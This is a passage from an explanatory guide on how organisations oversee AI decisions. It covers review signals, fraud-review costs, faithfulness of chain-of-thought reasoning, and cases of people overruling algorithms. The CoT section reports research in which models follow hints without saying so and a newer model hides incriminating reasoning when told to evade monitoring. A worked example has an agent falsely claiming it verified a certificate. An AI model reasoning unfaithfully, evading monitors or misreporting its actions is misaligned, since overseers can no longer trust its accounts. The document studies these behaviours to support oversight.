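| AI was wrong, and the final answer overruled it | 80% | 47% |

The tree therefore missed more of the AI's mistakes. Over all cases, its accuracy was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so per 100 cases the tree gained about eight correct answers and lost about three. If an uncaught AI error does more than about three times as much harm as overruling a correct output, the tree is the worse choice.

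The results for explained advice are less clear than the headline result. Berger and colleagues report that the tree won in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in two and lost in three, counting a win when the difference is more likely than not to exceed one point. In three of the 11, people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, which put them at an obvious disadvantage. In the other 13 conditions, only the skin cancer result clearly favoured the tree, by about three points, and two results clearly favoured advice. Both came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. The tree's largest loss there was to a display that gave the AI's answer and its accuracy, with no explanation.

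The choice of tiebreaker matters for the same reason. The weakest third of decision-makers did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when one of the best third broke the ties, but a point worse when another weak performer did. An organisation with a few excellent reviewers should save them for breaking ties.

All of these results come from combining answers people had already given in other experiments. At work, someone asked to break a tie would know the case was disputed, which might change how carefully they looked at it.

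### Choosing and combining the signals

| Signal | Mistakes it catches | Mistakes it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Wrong inputs, shortcuts in named inputs, cases where the reviewer knows something relevant | Chance errors, reasons the reviewer can't check | Reviewer's time on every case |
| Confidence | Errors in borderline cases | Confident errors from shortcuts, new kinds of case or changed conditions | Almost nothing per case, but needs past outcomes to check calibration |
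| Unfamiliarity check | Errors on new countries, products or customers | Errors on familiar-looking cases | Little computing, some false alarms |
| Second model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors both models share | Building and running another model |
| Independent person | Errors the person wouldn't make, especially with other information | Errors that people and the model share | One judgement per case, and a second in 20–49% of cases |

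As with explanations, a manager can use the perfect-reasoner calculation to estimate what a signal would add to people's decisions before paying for it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to adapt SHAP to highlight inputs with information missing from people's decisions. Showing people this adapted version alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than showing them ordinary SHAP alone.

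The cheap signals should come first, except that the retailer has to check for unfamiliar payments before it trusts any score:

1. Send payments from new countries, or of other unfamiliar kinds, straight to a person without a score.
2. Use confidence to divide the rest into payments the model settles and payments it holds.
3. Run the second model on the payments that the first would settle, and hold those on which they disagree.
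4. Have a reviewer judge each held payment from the order and the help-desk notes, before seeing the score.
5. If the reviewer and the model disagree, pass the payment to a senior reviewer, together with the explanation and the facts needed to check it.

The explanation comes last because it takes time to check and could influence the first reviewer. If the system holds 400 of 10,000 payments and a third of the reviewers' decisions differ from the model's, the last two steps take about 530 judgements. The first three steps will miss a confident error that both models share, so the retailer also has to give reviewers a random sample of the settled payments.

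## Explanations written by language models and agents

The explanations described so far come from software that measures how a model's output depends on its inputs. A language model, which writes text in answer to a request, can write its own explanation. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching files, sending emails or placing orders, and it can write an account of what it did. These explanations are easy to read, but they are more output from the same model and can be wrong in the same way as the answer.

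Suppose the retailer wants to buy 5,000 phone chargers from a new supplier for $60,000. An agent reads the supplier's documents and writes a risk memo for the purchasing manager, which rates the supplier as low-risk and recommends the order. The manager may have four kinds of evidence about how the agent reached that rating:

| Evidence | In this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "Low risk, because the charger has a valid safety certificate" | Only indirectly, by changing the facts and running the agent again |
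| Reasoning trace | Several pages of working that the model wrote before the memo | Only indirectly, in the same way |
| Cited source | A link to the certificate | Open it and read it |
| Log of actions | An automatic record of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent | Compare it with the records of the file store and the email system |

The manager can compare only sources and logs with something outside the model. Looking up a fact in a stated reason, such as the certificate's expiry date, shows whether the fact is true but not whether the rating depended on it.

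People easily mistake the supporting details in a language model's answer for an account of how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Many of them made this mistake, especially those who knew little about language models.

### How faithful written reasoning is

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. If hints change 40 answers and 10 of the traces mention the hint, the model scores 25% for faithfulness.

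Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published that score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with freely available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Traces mentioned a hint least often when it came from the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and next least often when it came from the user's opinion (53.9%). A manager who asks a model to double-check its memo in the same conversation gives it the first kind of hint. Young also searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Someone who reads only the memo is therefore much less likely to learn of the hint's influence than someone who also reads the trace.

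*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for a reasoning trace.) Hints still changed some of every model's answers, though wrong hints did so less often than right ones. Traces also mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones, which is reassuring because wrong hints are the ones that cause mistakes. The GPT-5.6 models, however, followed wrong hints fairly often, and their traces rarely mentioned it.

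These scores are hard to compare. Many newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the post's scores for those models are based on the summary. The scores also depend on which AI model does the judging. An older model gave DeepSeek-R1's traces a score close to the published 39%, while a newer one rated the same traces far more faithful. The higher scores of 2026 are therefore not good evidence that traces have improved.

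Hint tests also put the hint in the user's message, whereas an agent finds most of its information in documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested what difference this makes. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue to the user's own views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as an email chain. When an answer matched the user's views, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

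In all 15 models, the trace recorded this less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw documents than when it received a summary. Asking the models to name the source of every piece of information narrowed the gap between the message and the tool in some models and widened it in others.

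Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, look for tailored answers. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Without the trace, it did slightly worse when the clues came from the user's message, but not measurably worse when they came from a tool. If an agent gets nearly all its information from retrieved files, the trace may therefore add little to what a careful reader can see in the files and the answer.

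*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of a model's computation. When models could write longer traces, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair defence of the traces, but it is little help to the purchasing manager, who needs to know if an email from the sales team changed the risk rating, regardless of why the trace left it out.

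### Tasks that need written working

A model's reasoning trace is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, treats a trace as a scratchpad for tasks with many steps rather than as an account of the model's reasoning. Similarly, a person who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, and anyone can check these for mistakes.

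*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested this idea on 11 models by giving them hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints stated the answer, while others gave it in code, for example as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is therefore 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. Every model sometimes followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They did so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For coded hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and when models did follow one, the decoding appeared in the trace.

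Some models may have ignored the coded hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to use them, as Dhoot points out. Task difficulty also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written working, while most of the others couldn't. As models improve, they will need written working for fewer tasks. The trace also has to remain readable to be useful, and developers could lose that benefit if they train models in ways that discourage revealing text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its trace, a finding based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

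For the supplier memo, a trace could help the manager check the sum of 40 invoices in three currencies, because it should show each conversion. The trace is much weaker evidence of why the model rated the supplier as low-risk, because a model can write "low-risk" without any intermediate steps. A mistake in the trace is useful only if a reader can find it, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that this depends on how the trace presents its steps.

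### How people respond to fluent reasons

A well-written explanation tends to make people agree with a model whether or not it is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in one of three styles:

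| What people saw | Share who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 30.0% |
| With a neutral explanation | 31.2% |
| With a mildly persuasive explanation | 22.5% |
| With an extremely persuasive explanation | 23.8% |

Each condition had 80 people, so the largest difference is seven people and could be due to chance. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly either. But people followed the prediction significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. Further analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

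Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A language model's answer was right half the time, and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
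|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

People were most likely to reject wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but adding an explanation led them to accept more of the right ones. The better display therefore depends partly on how often the model is right. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did in the experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would lead them to accept about 5.9 more right answers per 100 and catch 0.9 fewer wrong ones. Sources alone are the better choice if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about 6.7 times as much as rejecting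 a right one. Ordering chargers that nobody is allowed to sell could easily be that expensive.

The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. Most of their answers were still wrong, so a record that someone clicked a link doesn't prove that they found the mistake.

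Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference, but readers can at least notice a contradiction without outside help.

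*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people had the most trouble spotting missing steps. People who agreed with the model's conclusion also examined its reasoning less. A purchasing manager who already wants a supplier is therefore a poor choice as the only reviewer of a model's memo recommending it.

One possible remedy is to show people arguments for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Their figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 55% with the reasoning trace, 58% with an argument for the answer and 47% with arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people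 tell right answers from wrong. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences may be due to chance, and people who saw the trace judged as many answers correctly overall as those who saw arguments for and against.

Explanations seem to help more when they give specific evidence than when they argue in general terms. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players worked with AI teammates that gave an answer, a confidence score and an explanation. Players abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They also favoured explanations with quotations and with wording close to the question, though signs that the AI had understood the question better predicted a right answer. The study didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions may account for some of these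 results.

### What staff learn from mistakes and warnings

People rely less on an AI tool the more often they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the easiest or the hardest diagrams. People then bid for the right to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

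If the tool had worked as often for participants as in the demonstration, using it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent fall in value. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was about one cent and not significant. Seeing a few mistakes therefore seems a poor way for staff to learn how far to trust an AI. A manager can instead record how often each type of claim it makes turns out to be false.

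*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that give information on an organisation's behalf, such as customer service chatbots and tools for employees. In that research, general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Sources, visible inconsistencies and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

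Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and point out that most studies measure only reliance. The distinction matters at work because each step can fail by itself. A reviewer who doubts the certificate but can't get to it before the deadline needs more time. One who opens it but misses the model number needs a better display of the evidence, and one who notices the model number but approves the order anyway needs clearer instructions.

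A warning also does little to protect the organisation. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts in several countries have also sanctioned lawyers for submitting citations fabricated by AI systems, treating this as a failure to check.

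### Checking the supplier memo

The retailer can check the memo in five steps.

**Ask for checkable claims.** "The supplier appears reliable" gives a reviewer nothing to look up. The manager should tell the agent to state one fact at a time, with the document, the page and the words that support it. To catch omissions, the manager should also supply a fixed list of questions and require an answer to each, including "not found". The memo then contains these claims:

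| Claim | Cited source | Decision if it is false | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charger has a safety certificate valid until 2028 | Certificate | Don't order | A valid certificate for an older charger |
| Sales rose by 16% last year | Annual accounts | Probably order anyway | A rise from $8.1 million to $9.4 million |
| No customer accounts for more than 20% of sales | Notes to the accounts | Order less, or find a second supplier | The largest accounts for 18% |
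| There have been no recalls in five years | Public recall register | Don't order | No entries |

The reviewer first opens the sources for the claims that would change the decision. The certificate is real and its expiry date is correct, but the model number belongs to an older charger. Without this check, the retailer would have been left with $60,000 of chargers it couldn't sell. If one such claim in 100 is false and reading the source always reveals the error, each check saves $600 on average, while ten minutes of a reviewer's time might cost $10. The reviewer can check the sales figure later, because even a large mistake in it probably wouldn't change the decision.

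This kind of priority is even more important in longer memos. If a memo makes 40 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

A reviewer can test what influenced an agent's rating by changing the documents it was given and running it again. Suppose the agent's folder also contains an email in which the purchasing manager hopes to sign by Friday. That shouldn't affect the supplier's risk rating, so the reviewer deletes the email and reruns the agent several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the agent rates the supplier as low-risk in all ten runs with the email but in only four of ten without it, the email almost certainly influenced the rating, even if no memo or trace mentions it. The reviewer can also remove something that should matter, such as the certificate.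 If the rating stays the same, the certificate was probably not the main reason for it, though other documents may have been enough by themselves.

**Comparing independent runs.** Each run should start in a new conversation, without the earlier memo. Suppose three of five runs repeat the claim about the certificate and two report that the certificate covers an older charger. The reviewer should open the certificate rather than take a majority vote, because all three may have copied the claim from the same web page. Agreement can also mislead people who already have the right answer. In the quiz tournament studied by Gor and colleagues, players switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AI teammates agreed on the same wrong answer.

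**Organisations should require a record of actions and approvals.** The trace in this example includes the sentence "I have verified the certificate". According to the log, the agent opened only the supplier's product page, which advertises a certificate valid until 2028, and copied the link from there. The reviewer can see how the mistake arose and tell the agent to open every document it cites. The team can also search the logs for other memos that cite sources the agent never opened.

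### What to record when an agent acts

The software that gives the agent access to files and other systems should write the log automatically. If the agent writes it, the log is just another stated reason. For each action, it should record:

- the time, the tool and the exact request the agent sent;
- the result, including a copy of any document as it was at that moment;
- any change the agent made, such as a new order or an edited record;
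- the person who approved the action, what that person saw, and who had the authority to stop it.

The copies matter because suppliers change their websites, and a reviewer needs the other documents to rerun the agent without a suspicious one. An approval should also cover a specific action, such as "order 5,000 chargers of this model for $60,000", because "go ahead" after a long conversation could refer to the memo or to the order. If the agent then orders 50,000, a reviewer can tell from the log whether the manager approved the wrong number or the agent exceeded the approval.

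A log can show that the agent opened the email about signing by Friday, but not how much the email influenced the rating. Finding that out requires a rerun. The log also doesn't record anything the agent does outside the logged tools, so the retailer should compare it each month with records the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments and suppliers' order confirmations. A payment with no matching log entry means the log is incomplete, and the retailer should find out why before letting the agent place more orders.

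## Deciding when to intervene

Once a check, a confidence score or a second opinion suggests that an output is wrong, someone has to decide what to do about it. People can intervene in one case, in a class of similar cases, or in the model as a whole. At the retailer, the options are:

| Level | Example | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A held payment | Release it, refuse it or escalate it |
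| A class of cases | All held payments to new addresses abroad | Change the threshold, call every customer before refusing, or have people decide without the score |
| The model | The fraud model | Repair, suspend or withdraw it |

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2025) similarly distinguishes rejecting a single decision from changing the rules for certain types of future case. Herrmann argues that intervention should be the exception, and that an organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that people have to correct repeatedly. For example, releasing the payment of one customer who has just moved abroad needs no further action, but if reviewers do this 20 times a week, the manager should change how the system handles such customers.

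### Release, refuse or escalate

Take a $200 payment, and let p be the probability of fraud once the reviewer has checked the facts. A missed fraud costs $600 and a blocked customer $160, so the expected costs are:

release = 600p

refuse = 160(1 − p)

The two costs are equal when p = 160 / 760, or about 21%. Releasing the payment is cheaper below that threshold, and refusing it is cheaper above. Both costs rise in proportion to the payment, so the threshold is the same for $20 as for $2,000.

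Now suppose the reviewer can also escalate the payment to a senior reviewer, who calls the customer. This takes $30 of staff time, and the senior reviewer still gets 10% of frauds and 10% of honest payments wrong:

escalate = 30 + 0.1 × 600p + 0.1 × 160(1 − p) = 46 + 44p

| Probability of fraud | Release | Refuse | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30.00 | $152.00 | $48.20 | Release |
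| 15% | $90.00 | $136.00 | $52.60 | Escalate |
| 40% | $240.00 | $96.00 | $63.60 | Escalate |
| 70% | $420.00 | $48.00 | $76.80 | Refuse |

Escalation is the cheapest choice between about 8% and 56%. This range depends on the size of the payment, because the $30 is fixed. For a $2,000 payment, the range is about 3% to 69%. For payments below about $59, escalation is never worth the money.

The width of the band also depends on the senior reviewer's accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* assumed that a senior analyst takes ten minutes and always reaches the right decision. If the retailer's senior reviewers were always right, the band for a $200 payment would widen to between 5% and 81%. If they were wrong 30% of the time, it would shrink to between 17% and 28%. Escalating to a colleague who has the same information and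 no more time is of little use.

### When staff time is short

Of the 10,000 payments that the retailer's readable model scored, 3,600 fall inside the band. The system now holds only the 400 that scored 40% and releases the rest unseen. If senior reviewers can't check 3,600 payments, they should start with those where escalation saves the most:

| Score | Payments | Best choice without escalation | Saving from escalation, per payment |
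|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,600 | Release | $37.40 |
| 40% | 400 | Refuse | $32.40 |
| 12.5% | 1,600 | Release | $23.50 |

Escalation saves the most on payments that score 21%, where releasing and refusing are equally bad. The riskiest payments are a lower priority, because refusing a payment that scored 40% is already a fairly good decision. If there are too many cases for the staff, the manager can add a notional charge to each escalation and raise it until the number is manageable. An extra $30 narrows the range of escalated scores to between 14% and 41%, and an extra $50 narrows it to between 17% and 31%.

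Some organisations can act on only a fixed number of cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a team that could inspect only about 300 rental buildings a month. If an inspector overrules the model and skips a building, the next building on the list gets the visit. The inspector therefore has to judge whether the next building is a better use of the visit, and a fixed threshold doesn't help with that.

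### When an explanation is worth reading

Reading an explanation also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it can change what the reviewer does. Suppose a payment has a 40% probability of fraud, and the best action is to escalate it, at a cost of $63.60. The explanation points to the new address, so the reviewer checks the help-desk notes. In 30% of such cases, the notes show that the customer has moved, and the probability of fraud falls to 5%. In the other 70%, the notes don't mention a move, and the probability rises to 55%.

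The reviewer then releases the first group, at an expected cost of $30 each, and escalates the second, at $70.20 each. The average cost is 0.3 × $30 + 0.7 × $70.20 = $58.14, a saving of $5.46 per payment. If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, reading the explanation and checking the notes is worthwhile if it takes no more than about five minutes per payment.

If the notes could only move the probability to 30% or 50%, the reviewer would escalate the payment either way, so the saving would be zero. The time would be wasted unless the findings helped the senior reviewer.

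With explanations, the merchant's analysts decided more slowly but no better, and they did not escalate fewer payments. They escalated 2.2% of payments with the score alone and 2.6% to 3.2% with the three real explanations, a difference that could be chance.

### Overruling a faulty score

The calculations above assume that a reviewer who disagrees with the model has good reason to. Some of the best field evidence that people can overrule a model well comes from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where faulty database queries produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with those the call workers saw.

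If the workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated the same share of calls at each displayed score, whether or not the score was right. In fact they responded differently to many of the wrong scores:

- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others.
- Among calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated 66% overall, but 57% of those that it had marked by mistake.
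- Among calls that it should have marked, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when one of the underlying risk scores was more than 12 points too low.

A decision that agrees with the corrected score isn't necessarily right, but the results of the investigations were consistent with the corrected scores. Among the families investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and to 15% of the others.

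The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values for the inputs the tool had read as zero. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool showed them only a score, without an explanation or its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. An organisation can reduce that risk by putting a link to the record next to each input.

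In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The finding about scores that were too low held up, but the evidence on calls marked by mistake was weaker. Workers seem to have investigated these calls more often than similar unmarked ones, but there were only 41 of them and the difference did not meet the study's strict test of significance. Some workers may have investigated marked calls because they needed a supervisor's approval not to.

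The fault also affected some kinds of call more than others. Workers may therefore have responded to signs of danger in those calls without noticing that the score was wrong. The children benefited either way, but the study is weaker evidence that workers could detect a faulty score than that they used information besides the score.

The workers' decisions were also more equal than the tool's would have been. They investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If the county had investigated the same share of calls overall but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The gap was smaller because workers also considered things the score left out. They were no more willing to overrule the score for one group than for the other.

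This was a favourable case for people because they could access the correct data. If a wrong score comes from chance, they have no more accurate record to check.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

A study of bail decisions is much less encouraging. Bail judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and in many places they see an algorithm's recommendation first. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

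*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, suggests that the successful judges may be better at picking out what is relevant in the additional information they have. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

Judges and call workers both had information that the algorithm lacked, so extra information alone can't explain the different results. One likely reason is that many of the call workers' overrides corrected scores based on wrong data, while the judges mostly disagreed with a forecast of someone's behaviour. People also struggle to give a model's advice the right weight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites earlier research in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they were not.

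Overrides can also make decisions less equal. In a 2024 study of sentencing covered by *Man and machine*, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also cite a study from Maryland, where human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too harsh and others too light. Judges tended to discount the harsh ones, but became more lenient when recommendations for violent offences were too light.

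A recommendation can influence people even when it adds no information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the drawbacks of a decision for the judge, for example because a judge who followed it can expect less blame if things go wrong.

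Managers create similar disincentives. If the retailer reprimands reviewers for missed frauds but never hears about blocked customers, its reviewers will learn to refuse. Requiring a supervisor's approval for every release would also encourage refusals.

### Measuring the quality of overrides

Since some people overrule well and others badly, the retailer has to measure its own reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each released 100 payments of $200 that had scored 40% and that the system had recommended refusing:

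| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among the released payments | 12 | 35 |
| Cost of releasing them | $7,200 | $21,000 |
| Cost if the reviewer had refused them | $14,080 | $10,400 |
| Result of the overrides | $6,880 saved | $10,600 lost |

If the model is calibrated, 100 payments chosen at random would contain about 40 frauds. Reviewer A did far better than that and evidently has information the model lacks. Reviewer B's 35 could easily be due to chance. The manager can let reviewer A keep releasing payments and tell reviewer B to escalate them unless a record, such as a confirmed change of address, clears the customer.

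This comparison works only for released payments, because the retailer seldom learns whether a refused payment was honest. Bail has the same problem, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods for it. The retailer can learn about its refusals by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse.

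### Changing how the system treats a class of cases

The same costs apply to a class of cases, where p is the share that are frauds. In the retailer's trial, the system held 200 payments to new addresses abroad, 60 of which were frauds, so p is 30%. Releasing them all would cost $36,000 and refusing them all $22,400. Calling every customer would cost $11,840, including the cost of the senior reviewers' mistakes, so the rule that reviewers must call before refusing saves more than it costs.

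Explanations can help define the class more narrowly. If most of the errors involve connections that the outdated lookup table lists as foreign, the manager can require a call for those payments and let reviewers treat the others as before. But if nobody tests the cause that the explanations suggest, the new rule may miss most of the errors.

Before changing a threshold, the manager should try the new one on past cases. Herrmann gives the example of a plant operator who thinks a maintenance system raises too many alarms about a pump. The operator raises the alarm threshold, then checks whether the system would still have warned of earlier failures. The retailer can likewise run last year's payments through the new threshold and count the fraudulent ones it would have released.

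### Stopping a model: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's decision to abandon its welfare model is well documented because Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw obtained several versions of the model and its results for different groups of applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

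Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use a model for the first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from its inputs, so people can inspect those contributions. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

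The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the ones that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether this version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants fairly depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
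| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also assessed its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the team reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. This nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between the two groups, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, written for the pilot, the city stated that the model treated groups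 more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than staff did.

The mid-2023 pilot contradicted much of this. The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, which flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In late November 2023, the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

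The city could have foreseen the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had warranted an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the true shares were 50% and 7% and nothing else differed. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which would then correspond to a real probability of only about 9%:

odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

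Lighthouse Reports note that a higher threshold would have solved this problem, but find the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Part of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 women and 66 of 800 men, the gap would be about as large as the reported one and could easily be accidental.

The readable design had benefits. The city and outsiders could see what the model used, and journalists could work out how it would score an imaginary applicant. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project but persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. But gender and nationality were not inputs, so they could not appear in an explanation of a score. The city had to count wrong flags by group to find out who was being treated unfairly, and the test on older applications had given different results from the pilot.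 The computer scientist Hilde Weerts similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened.

Whether the city was right to stop the pilot depends on the alternative. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Stopping meant going back to caseworkers, and the city had itself measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Fairness alone was therefore not enough to decide whether to stop. A better reason for stopping was that the model subjected more people to investigation and was no better at finding errors, so it had no advantage to justify its risks.

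According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If both had screened the same applications, the city would have known whether the caseworkers' screening, to which it was returning, was better or worse than the model's.

### Triggers fixed in advance

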